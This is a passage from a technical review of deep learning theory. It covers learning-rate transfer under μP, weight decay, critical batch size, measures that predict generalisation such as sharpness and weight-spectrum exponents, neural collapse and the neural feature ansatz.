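Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at a width where the loss is still improving. If the loss had stopped improving too, there would be no reason to train the larger network. *Tensor Programs V* presents this difference between the learning rate and the loss as a puzzle, and compares the best hyperparameters to a macroscopic variable and the network's function and loss to fine details. But the loss is itself an average over many examples, so averaging alone doesn't make a quantity settle quickly as networks widen.

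In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), Hayou proved for linear networks that the best learning rate approaches a fixed, non-zero value as the width grows. This doesn't establish how soon it gets there. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, therefore compared two speeds. Suppose that at width n the best achievable loss is about n^(−α) above its infinite-width value and the best learning rate is about n^(−β) away from its own. Near the minimum, an error in the learning rate raises the loss by roughly the square of the error. Copying the rate from a network of width n to a much wider one therefore costs about n^(−2β). With a large compute budget, transfer beats direct tuning only if

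2β > α

If α and β are both 1, tuning on a network ten times as wide reduces the loss gap tenfold and the extra loss from copying the setting a hundredfold. Ghosh and colleagues proved this for tuning the penalty in a form of ridge regression with random features.

μP does not guarantee it, however. They also trained two-layer networks to tell whether a point lies inside or outside a sphere, which takes a great many neurons to do well. The best learning rate kept drifting as the networks widened, and transfer had no clear advantage. On another artificial task, the best rate stayed put for a range of widths and then suddenly shifted at 8,192.

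In a small Llama-style transformer trained with Adam, the best learning rate at width 128 was still essentially the best at width 2,048, although the loss kept improving as width increased. Ghosh and colleagues split each layer's contribution to the fall in loss into two parts, one from the directions that contributed most and one from all the others. The top 60 directions accounted for most of the improvement and gave nearly the same curve at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks but hardly affected which learning rate was best.

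Ghosh and colleagues chose the number of directions to find a part that did not depend on width, so the stability of that part isn't surprising by itself. The more informative result is that this part also nearly determined the best learning rate. With Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions, the improvement was spread over many more directions and transfer was less accurate. This fits the explanation, though they describe their evidence for it as qualitative.

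### Where the derivation stops matching practice

The argument for dividing the learning rate by the width assumes that an update pushes a neuron's sum consistently in one direction. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how far this is true. They define the alignment of an update ΔW with a layer's inputs X as

|ΔWX| / (|ΔW| |X|)

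and the alignment of the weights W in the same way. μP assumes that the first divided by the second grows as the square root of the width. In Llama-style models, this ratio started near the expected value but soon fell to about 1, whatever the width.

Large batches help explain this. Each token's contribution to an update is aligned with that token's own activations, but the combined effect of the other tokens dominates when the batch has many more tokens than the layer has inputs. Here a batch had about a million tokens, and the layers had at most 6,144 inputs.

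Once the ratio is 1, wide and narrow networks need the same relative change in their weights, so the lower learning rate that μP prescribes for wide networks is too low. Stronger weight decay can compensate. In AdamW, the usual form of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. The weights eventually reach a size at which the decay balances the updates, and the relative change per step is then proportional to √(ηλ).

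When a network becomes 16 times as wide, μP divides the learning rate η by 16. The relative change then drops to a quarter of its previous value if the weight decay λ stays the same, but is unchanged if λ rises 16-fold. Several groups had already found that μP transfers well only when λ rises in this way, which is called independent weight decay, and Kosson and colleagues confirmed this.

They argue that μP's lower learning rate helps mainly at the start of training, as an extra warm-up. They replaced it with an explicit warm-up that raised the learning rate exponentially. Training settings could also transfer well with this warm-up, but it sometimes needed tuning, and training was less stable at high learning rates.

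Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, took μP apart in a different way. Their standard set-up already divides every learning rate by the width n, which leaves four differences:

| Setting | Standard | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the embedding layer | shrinks as 1/n | constant |
| Learning rate of the normalisation layers | shrinks as 1/n | constant |
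| Initial variance of the last layer's weights | 1/n | 1/n² |
| Factor applied to attention scores, for attention heads of size d | 1/√d | 1/d |

They trained all 16 combinations at widths from 128 to 2,048. Changing only the embedding layer's learning rate made the standard set-up transfer about as well as μP. Making the opposite change to μP made training unstable. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate partway through an otherwise standard run also removed the instability. They used only one seed per configuration, but a similar change to the first layer of an image network had the same effect.

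The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both of Kalra and Barkeshli's set-ups divide the hidden layers' learning rate by the width, and Kosson and colleagues question whether that division is right later in training. The studies do differ on weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the more stable set-ups transferred well without it, at least when every network trained for the same number of steps.

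Training length is harder to account for, because μP's derivation keeps the number of steps fixed as width grows. Developers usually give larger networks more data, often about 20 tokens per weight, so at a constant batch size the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the width. With data scaled this way, Kalra and Barkeshli found that stronger weight decay made wide networks more sensitive to small errors in the learning rate. Shrinking ηλ, the product of the learning rate and weight decay, as the inverse square of the width reduced how much the best learning rate drifted, but changed the shape of the loss curve around it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that μP's benefit comes mostly early in training unless weight decay is adjusted.

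Increasing depth raises a scaling problem similar to the one for width. In a transformer with L layers, each layer adds its output to a running total. The sum of these contributions grows as √L if they are unrelated and as L if they all point the same way. Theorists have therefore tried multiplying each contribution by 1/√L or by 1/L. As L grows, the running total changes from layer to layer like a random walk under the first rule and smoothly under the second. Simon and colleagues report that transformers reach qualitatively different solutions under the two rules, and nobody yet knows which is better to study. According to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), researchers also disagree about whether settings transfer across depth at all.

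μP was never meant to cover everything. *Tensor Programs V* excludes settings whose main purpose is to prevent overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the network. The same limit applies to fine-tuning on a small dataset.

### Finite networks as approximations of infinite ones

Weather forecasters approximate a continuous atmosphere with a grid of points, and a finer grid usually gives a smaller error. Many theorists similarly think of networks as rough versions of an infinitely wide and deep network. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and suggest that it might also cover finite learning rates, batches and datasets. On this view, a larger network does better because its approximation error is smaller, and the only advantage of a smaller network is that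 it costs less.

Some evidence supports the hypothesis for width. Under μP, wider networks had lower training losses. Yang and Hu calculated the infinite-width limit exactly for word2vec, a simple method of learning word vectors, and tested it on analogies such as "man is to woman as what is to queen?" The infinite network did best, and finite ones approached its score as they got wider.

Simon and colleagues also say that a general benefit of finite size would falsify the hypothesis if nobody could get that benefit in any other way. Until someone specifies which alternatives count, the hypothesis will be difficult to refute. If a narrow network overfit a small dataset less than a wide one, for instance, a defender could reply that weight decay would help the wide one just as much. Similarly, the swings that large learning rates cause at the edge of stability can speed up training later in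 the run, but the central flow reproduces this effect with a smooth path, so finite steps aren't the only way to get it.

### How large a batch is worth using

Batch size involves a trade-off between time and compute. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so training needs fewer steps, but each step processes more examples. Splitting a batch across many processors lets a developer finish sooner, as long as the extra examples substantially reduce the number of steps.

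Let G be the gradient averaged over all the data and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. The trace tr(Σ) is the total variance of those gradients. A batch of B examples estimates G with a variance of tr(Σ)/B. The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which this variance equals the squared length of G:

B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

If the variance is 1,000 and the squared length is 1, the noise scale is 1,000 examples. This ratio plays a similar role to the Reynolds number, because the effect of B depends on how large it is compared with the noise scale.

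To see why, take a loss with the same curvature h in every direction. A step of gradient descent lowers it on average by

η|G|² − ½η²h(|G|² + tr(Σ)/B)

The learning rate that makes this as large as possible is

η = (1/h) / (1 + B_noise/B)

and the resulting improvement is smaller than the noise-free one by the same factor, 1 + B_noise/B. If that factor stays constant during training, the number of steps must grow by it. Writing B_crit for the noise scale in this role gives

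steps = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit/B)

examples = minimum examples × (1 + B/B_crit)

At the critical batch size, B_crit, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. A batch size of B_crit/4 takes 5 times the minimum number of steps but only 1.25 times the minimum number of examples, while 4B_crit takes 1.25 times the minimum number of steps and 5 times the minimum number of examples. Beyond B_crit, a developer uses a lot more compute for a small reduction in training time.

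The formula for η also explains a rule of thumb for small batches. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, and halving the number of steps, leaves the training path nearly unchanged. Simon and colleagues note that for optimisers like Adam, the learning rate should grow only as the square root of the batch size.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish et al., 2018) tested the noise scale by comparing it with full training runs at many batch sizes. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks where that size ranged from 20 to more than 10 million. OpenAI's report on GPT-3 later mentioned the method.

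The theory assumes plain gradient descent, while language models train with Adam. Without equal curvature in all directions, the correct formula also involves the Hessian H:

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

This takes too much computation to calculate for a large model. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the critical batch size directly in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They trained copies of a checkpoint for 2 billion more tokens, each with a different batch size, and looked for the largest batch size whose final loss was at most 0.01 above that of any smaller one.

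In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude and followed a roughly similar course only in the smaller model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition and not an exact estimate.

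The direct measurement also has a weakness late in training, when 2 billion more tokens barely improve the loss. By the refitted 2022 scaling law, going from 300 to 302 billion tokens lowers the loss by only about 0.0003, so a batch that wasted most of its tokens could still pass a test with a tolerance of 0.01. A complete training run provides stronger evidence. Merrill and colleagues started the 1-billion-weight model with small batches and doubled the batch size twice as the critical size rose. This run took 43% fewer steps than the original and finished with a slightly lower loss.

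Other researchers have measured a single critical batch size for a whole run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and others fitted in 2024:

B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47

where both B_crit and the amount of training data D are in tokens. This gives about 3.4 million tokens for a run of 100 billion and 7.9 million for a run of 600 billion. Model size doesn't appear in the formula, in line with the similar results for the two OLMo models. To be safe, the paper reduces the formula's value by 20% and rounds it down to a power of two.

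### How much the theory contributed

The critics who see these transfer rules as the main practical success of learning mechanics also argue that people could have found the rules without it, by experiment or from toy models.

Someone could plausibly have found these rules without studying infinitely wide networks, because the argument about a neuron's sum is short. Kalra and Barkeshli's finding that most of the benefit comes from one learning rate makes this more plausible, since someone might have found that change by chance. Still, this is much easier to see afterwards. Engineers had usually tuned one learning rate for the whole network, and trying different values would not have shown them that the embeddings needed their own. In *Tensor Programs V*, a transformer of width 8,192 tuned this way did worse than one under μP. Yang and Hu had derived the rules before these experiments by asking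 what an infinitely wide network would need to learn features.

Developers also use these rules in practice. Kosson and colleagues list several openly documented language models that use versions of μP, and say that xAI's Grok-2 appears to use one too, based on its configuration files. Some developers instead fit a formula to the best learning rates of small models. This needs no theory of how width affects training, but the searches take a lot of compute and the formula may fail outside the range it was fitted on.

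Simon and colleagues argue that partial theories can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. Besides transfer, they cite scaling laws, new optimisers and data attribution methods. Scaling laws are a weak example, since researchers found them by fitting curves. Simon and colleagues also compare deep learning to the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped inspire it. The comparison is a good reason to expect a theory eventually, but it doesn't show that engineers need one now.

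For both width and batch size, theory provided a good first guess that experiments then had to correct. μP's instructions were useful even though its assumptions fail for most of a training run. The noise scale identified a real trade-off but put the critical batch size far too low in language models. A first guess is still useful when one training run can cost millions of dollars. Neither theory nor trial and error has settled how weight decay should change with width when the amount of data also grows. If a theory predicted the answer before it was found by experiment, the critics would find that theory harder to dismiss.

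## Statistical comparisons of thousands of trained networks

The transfer rules began with a calculation about wide networks, but researchers can also look for useful observables with very little theory. They train many networks and check which measurements correlate with good test performance. They usually try to predict the generalisation gap, which is the test error minus the training error. Learning theorists have proposed dozens of measures that should increase with the gap, many taken from worst-case guarantees. A guarantee too loose to predict the size of the gap may still rank networks correctly by their gaps.

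### Ranking networks by one number

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large comparison. They took a small convolutional network, a type used for images, and tried three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width), giving 2,187 combinations. Repeating the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.01. After a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the training data better than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted much of their ranking by generalisation.

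They scored about 40 measures with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of networks agrees if the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total. Four networks form six pairs, so if five agree and one disagrees, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

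A measure can get a high τ by detecting a single hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues imagined a measure that ranks networks of different depths perfectly and networks of equal depth at random. Its τ over all pairs would be 0.36. They therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, and averaged the results over all seven hyperparameters. The imaginary measure would score only 0.11 on this average.

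| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average τ, one hyperparameter at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on the layers' largest singular values | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random errors of about 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

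Networks that the first two measures rate as more complex, and so more likely to overfit, tended to have smaller gaps. The best measure was a form of sharpness. Jiang and colleagues searched for the most damaging change to the weights, scaling the change to each weight by that weight's size, and recorded how large the change could be before the network's training error reached 10%. When two networks differed in one hyperparameter, this measure ranked them correctly about 76% of the time.

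They also tested how much information each measure adds about the gap when up to two of the hyperparameters are already known. The same form of sharpness scored highest, but only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the true gap with random errors of 5 percentage points added.

### The worst case

A measure that is usually right can still be wrong every time about one particular change, and an average can hide this. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a theory should be judged by its weakest result instead. They compared configurations that differed in only one of learning rate, width, depth, dataset or amount of training data. They trained each configuration with ten seeds, which gave 100 pairs of networks per comparison and 1.6 million rankings in all. Each of the 24 measures they tested got every pair wrong in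 at least one comparison.

This standard is strict, since a single failure among so many comparisons may be an oddity. The results for each kind of change are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would shrink the gap, although some norms grew with more data in shallow, narrow networks. Norms did better than other measures when the learning rate changed.

The measures had much more trouble with changes in depth. The few with some success came from PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees about networks with randomly jittered weights. One of these did well when the depth setting went from 3 to 4 but failed completely when it went from 4 to 5. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. Width hardly tested the measures, because changing it altered the gap by more than the noise in only 328 of 4,000 comparisons.

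By 2020, researchers had measures that worked for some changes but not for others. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, reached a harsher conclusion by making changes that barely affect test error and checking whether the measures also changed little. One measure they tested was the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output and sums the products. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on small pictures of clothing. Switching from gradient descent with momentum to Adam, at the same learning rate, reduced the path norm about a millionfold. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it again. The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training example, falling slowly under momentum and rising about a hundredfold under Adam.

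A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder and the test errors differed widely.

Zhang and Louis had more success with a bound that ignores the trained weights. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set, which is lower for harder data. This bound ranked the three datasets correctly and tracked the fall in error with more examples. But it can't reflect the choice of optimiser, and their method of calculating it leaves out changes in the representations, so it misses most of what distinguishes rich training from lazy training.

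Other recent candidates use a network's representations instead of its weights. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the representations' effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. After controlling for the networks' capacity, Yadav found a correlation of 0.75 between effective dimension and accuracy. In 15 language models, the change in effective dimension from input to output had a correlation of 0.69 with the quality of the representations, while model size had almost no correlation with it. Because there were only 15 models, the 95% interval around 0.69 is wide, from about 0.27 to 0.89. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) reports that a related measure tracks test error more closely in the deeper layers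 of an image network than in the early ones.

### One function, two values of sharpness

Sharpness did best in the first large comparison, but there is a basic objection to it. Take a network with two weights, f(x) = abx, and one training example with x = 1 and y = 1. The loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

Any weights with ab = 1 fit the example perfectly. As in the one-mode linear network, the sharpness there is the sum of the squared weights, a² + b², so it is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Both networks compute f(x) = x, so they have the same test error on any data.

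*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that the same trick works for ReLU networks, which can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing what they compute. A network therefore doesn't have to be flat to do well, but sharpness may still be informative about the networks people actually train, because training does not rescale weights arbitrarily. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, gradient descent could not settle at (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is far above the limit of 2/η = 20.

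The usual correction, adaptive sharpness, changes each weight in proportion to its size, which is equivalent to multiplying the Hessian's entry for two weights by the sizes of both. In the example, the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so every entry becomes 1 and the adaptive sharpness is 2 at both points. Another problem is that once a classifier has fitted the training examples, doubling its last layer's weights lowers its sharpness by making it more confident, even though its answers stay the same. Researchers can remove this effect by dividing the outputs by their standard deviation.

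*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) instead combines sharpness with the weight norm in a single bound, because rescaling the weights often lowers one and raises the other. Combining them doesn't help in the two-weight example, where the squared norm is also a² + b², so both quantities are higher at (10, 0.1).

### How the corrected versions fared

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more modern networks. Among 56 image transformers with test errors from 22% to 37%, sharpness had a near-zero or negative correlation with error, so the flattest networks sometimes had the highest error. The paper also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds. Their error rates on one difficult test ranged from 45% to 95%, but the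 correlation with sharpness was at most 0.04.

These networks may have been too large, or may not have fitted their training data closely enough. To check, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10, kept only those with at most 1% training error, and compared twelve definitions of sharpness. Adaptive sharpness ranked convolutional networks well by test error when they had been trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures). Across all the convolutional networks, τ was 0.30 with the correction for output size and −0.36 without it. For transformers, there was no strong positive correlation even among networks trained with the same augmentation.

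Networks trained at higher learning rates were flatter, but whether they also performed better depended on the task. High rates often help when training an image network from scratch. In a set of 72 networks fine-tuned from CLIP, a model trained on a huge collection of images and captions, higher rates damaged the features CLIP had already learned, and the flatter networks did worse on unusual images such as sketches. This explains how earlier studies could find a good correlation between flatness and performance in one setting that vanished or reversed in another.

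A simple model suggests that no single version of sharpness could work everywhere. In this model, each input has its own pair of weights, and the network multiplies input i by βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitable rescaling, the average rise in loss under random changes to the weights measures the sum of the sizes of the βᵢ, and the rise under the worst change measures the largest size. For β = (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum is 1 and the largest is 1. For β = (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the sum is 1.6 and the largest is 0.4, so the two versions rank these solutions in opposite orders. The sum is the better guide if the right answer depends on only a few inputs, and the largest size is better if it depends on all of them, so a researcher has to know something about the data to choose between them.

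New versions of sharpness keep appearing. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) uses the entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the curvature is spread over directions, and reports a strong correlation with test performance. Adaptive sharpness also did well in its first tests, on small datasets, so it would be better to test Rényi sharpness across different training methods before relying on it. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) found that sharpness was among the leading measures for three image networks tested on degraded images, but the best measure depended strongly on the architecture and the kind of degradation.

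The best argument for sharpness is that penalising it during training, as sharpness-aware minimisation does, often improves test performance. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained some of their CIFAR-10 networks this way, and sharpness still did not rank the whole set correctly. Two of the same researchers had earlier found that the method relies on measuring sharpness on small groups of examples, so its success may have little to do with the flatness of the full training loss.

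### The exponents of weight spectra

Sharpness requires training data, which companies often keep private. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney have long argued that the weights alone are enough. For a layer with an N × M weight matrix W, they calculate the eigenvalues of

X = WᵀW / N

These eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W, divided by N. In a large matrix of independent random numbers, they fall in a band with sharp edges. After training, a few are usually much larger, and Martin and Mahoney describe this tail with a power law, in which the density of eigenvalues near λ is proportional to λ^(−α). A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. For example, half as many eigenvalues lie above 20 as above 10 when α is 2, and an eighth as many when α is 4.

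The fit has to determine where the tail starts as well as how steep it is. For a given starting value λ₀ and the n eigenvalues at or above it, the standard estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ₀)

The software tries many starting values for the tail and keeps the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data. The starting value affects α. For example, if the largest eigenvalues are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8, a tail that starts at 1 has an α of 2.1, and one that starts at 2 has an α of 2.7. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, which makes the estimate steadier, but two quite different starting values can still fit almost equally well.

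Martin and Hinrichs (2025) report in *SETOL* that 80 to 90% of layers in large, well-trained networks have an α between 2 and 6. They consider 2 ideal and lower values a sign of overfitting. Their theory treats the trained layer as the teacher in a student-teacher model and estimates the layer's quality by its average overlap with students that have a similar spectrum. This leads to a second condition for an ideal layer, that the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1. In a small three-layer network and in large public ones, they find that the two conditions roughly coincide.

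The agreement is interesting, but the theory takes the measured spectrum as an input, so it can't predict what α a training run will produce. The argument that 2 is a special value of α also needs a correction. The variance of such a distribution is infinite below 3, not just below 2 as Martin and Hinrichs write, and the mean becomes infinite at 2.

People already use the exponent in practice. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) compared α across checkpoints of a Polish language model to help decide which to keep. It took 2 to 6 as the healthy range, whereas *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives 2 to 4 and treats anything higher as under-trained, so the two papers would classify a layer with an α of 5 differently.

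### Evidence from public models

In 2021 Martin, Mahoney and a colleague reported that a combination of α and the largest eigenvalue predicted quality trends in hundreds of public models. The most recent large test is by Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*. Their measure needs only the last layer's weights and comes from Bayesian statistics. Apart from a constant, its simplest form is half the logarithm of

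(ordinary mean of the eigenvalues) / (geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

Lower values should mean better networks. Across public image classifiers, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71, considerably stronger than for measures based on α. The correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six models in the newer Qwen3.5 family.

Six models are very few, so even a worthless measure would show a correlation at least this strong in the right direction about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5. Larger models in a family also tend to be better, so sorting them by size would be a strong alternative. The measure failed for image transformers and for networks that use dropout before the last layer.

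Wilson and colleagues also followed single networks through training and found correlations with test loss of 0.93 to 0.98 for two image networks. They got these correlations by setting a constant in the formula using the epoch with the lowest test error. When they set it separately at each epoch, which requires no test data, the correlation was poor.

It is also unclear whether heavy tails explain the result. The ratio is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal. For a pure power-law tail, it rises from 1.21 at α = 3 to 1.54 at α = 2.5, so the heavier tail would score worse on this measure. Wilson and colleagues reach a different conclusion using another family of spectra, which has two parameters for heaviness. The measure improves as one of these parameters increases.

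Other researchers have looked for power laws in trained weights and found none. Martin and Hinrichs reply that one such team did not fit the exponent and the start of the tail together. *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (2026) reports a more telling result. The exponent of one layer predicted how test accuracy fell as the researchers corrupted more of the training labels (R² = 0.98 on held-out networks), but it failed to predict test accuracy when they varied the hyperparameters instead.

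### A trend that reverses

A trend can hold within every group of networks and reverse when the groups are combined, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose two shallow networks have exponents of 2.5 and 3.0 and accuracies of 82% and 80%, while two deep ones have exponents of 3.5 and 4.0 and accuracies of 92% and 90%. At either depth, the network with the lower exponent is more accurate. But when all four networks are compared, the one with the higher exponent is more accurate in four of the six pairs, so τ between exponent and accuracy is 0.33.

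In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) found this pattern in real networks. Jiang and others had organised a 2020 contest to predict test performance and released about 150 networks in groups of equal depth. In one of the two sets, trained on house numbers, networks with a lower average α were more accurate within each depth but less accurate when all depths were combined. The largest eigenvalue did the opposite, rising with accuracy at a fixed depth, contrary to what the classical bounds suggest, and falling overall. Multiplying α by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, as in the earlier study of public models, removed the reversal.

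Martin and Mahoney introduced average α as a measure of quality after a first look at these networks, so its success within the groups is not an independent test. The product came from earlier work, so its success is somewhat better evidence.

Statistics alone can't determine whether to use the grouped or the combined trend. An engineer choosing the weight decay for a network of fixed depth needs the trend within that depth, while someone choosing among finished networks of various depths needs a trend that holds across depths. Jiang and colleagues' second score guards against this problem by comparing networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, but it averages the results over all seven hyperparameters, which can hide a reversal in one of them.

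### Good rankings and good targets

These comparisons are most useful for ruling out theories. If a theory implies that larger singular values widen the generalization gap, and the opposite holds across thousands of networks, the theory is at least missing something important.

Comparing thousands of trained networks can show that a measure predicts good performance, but it is much weaker evidence that the measure causes it. A hyperparameter can affect both the measure and performance, as the learning rate affects sharpness and test error. Dziugaite and colleagues give a simpler example, the support vector machine, which separates two classes by a plane. It scores each example x by w · x and chooses the smallest-norm weights w that score every training example at least 1 in one class and at most −1 in the other. The distance from the plane to the nearest example is 1 divided by the norm,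 so a smaller norm means a wider margin, from which one can prove a bound on the error. But doubling w after training doubles the norm without changing any classification, so the norm is informative only because of how the training rule chose w.

Deliberately changing a measure would be a better test, but not a simple one. Jiang and colleagues point out that adding a measure to the training loss may make training harder for unrelated reasons. The optimiser may also already be keeping the measure low, so penalising it would achieve little even if the measure mattered.

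A ranking also contains less information than a law. Kendall's τ stays the same if one squares a positive measure or takes its logarithm, so a perfect score would not show how much the error changes when the measure doubles. And a theory needs to describe how the measure changes during training, which none of these comparisons addresses.

The error on a few thousand held-out examples would rank networks better than almost any measure discussed here, but as Dziugaite and colleagues note, it does not explain why one network does better than another. Sharpness ranks modern networks poorly, but in full-batch training theorists can predict where it will stop rising and largely explain why.

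## How far separately trained networks agree

A general theory can predict little beyond the loss unless some patterns in weights and representations recur across seeds, architectures and datasets. Researchers have found several such patterns. They can check some, such as neural collapse and the neural feature ansatz, in a single trained network, but they can see others only by comparing two networks.

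### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described what happens when an image classifier goes on training after it has fitted its training examples. They looked at the last hidden layer, whose vectors the final layer turns into an answer. With C classes, training brings about four changes:

1. The variance within each class shrinks towards zero.
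2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart. The cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), which is the widest equal separation possible.
3. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The network's answer becomes the class whose average is nearest.

The averages then form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. The angle between two averages, measured from the centre, is 120° for three classes, about 96° for ten and just over 90° for a thousand.

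Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks and examined the one with the lowest test error for each combination of three architectures and seven image datasets. The trend appeared across architectures and datasets. But in every run, all classes had equally many training images, the images were not randomly altered, and the loss was cross-entropy with weight decay. Training also continued long after accuracy on the training set had passed 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet, the largest and most varied dataset).

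Even then, the collapse was sometimes far from complete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that the variance within classes was about a ten-thousandth of the variance between them for handwritten digits, but exceeded it for ImageNet. When classes have different numbers of examples, the vectors still gather around their class averages, but the angles depend on those numbers, according to *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026). The paper proves that averaging the loss within each class first, and then across classes, restores the regular simplex.

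In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy improved while the collapse was under way. But collapse doesn't reliably go with better accuracy. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the vectors for test images don't collapse in the same way, and that in several settings more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on new ones.

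The average cosine between class averages, a common check for the simplex, cannot distinguish it from other arrangements of equal-length vectors that add up to zero. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that the average cosine of C such vectors is always −1/(C − 1). For example, the corners of a flat square and those of a regular tetrahedron both have an average of −1/3. In the tetrahedron all six pairs have that cosine, while in the square four pairs have 0 and two have −1, so telling them apart requires the spread of the cosines. Papyan and colleagues reported the spread, but an earlier version of Abrahao's work relied on the average.

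Language models don't show neural collapse. Abrahao treated the next token as the class and measured a late layer in 14 models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In 13 of them, 79–91% of the variance was between contexts with the same next token, where neural collapse would leave almost none. Abrahao argues that this variance stores information. Two contexts can have the same next word but differ in how likely the alternatives were, and the vectors have to encode that difference.

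How the variance divides is therefore itself a regularity. In thirteen of the fourteen models, only 4–12% of it separated broad categories of tokens, with no consistent trend across a hundredfold range of model sizes. The exception, GPT-2 XL, had 28%. This share also changed in a characteristic way during training. In Pythia it rose sharply between steps 32 and 64, peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. It then partly recovered in four of six model sizes. Abrahao registered four criteria for a similar pattern in OLMo-2, and the measurements met three of them.

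### The neural feature ansatz

The neural feature ansatz is the approximate law, introduced earlier, that connects a network's first-layer weights W₁ with the way its output f responds to its input x. The general form has an exponent:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ G^α, where G = average over x of ∇ₓf (∇ₓf)ᵀ

G is called the average gradient outer product. The law first appeared, with α = 1, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the 2024 paper. In networks trained on four face-image tasks, such as detecting a smile, the correlation between the law's two sides was at least 0.97. On 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. In the tabular experiments, the first layer's weights started near zero, which reduces the influence of their random starting values.

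G can also reveal what a network relies on. In a network that had learned to detect lipstick, G highlighted the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave everyone in the test pictures the same lips, accuracy fell by only 3.7%, compared with 27% when they gave everyone the same eyes.

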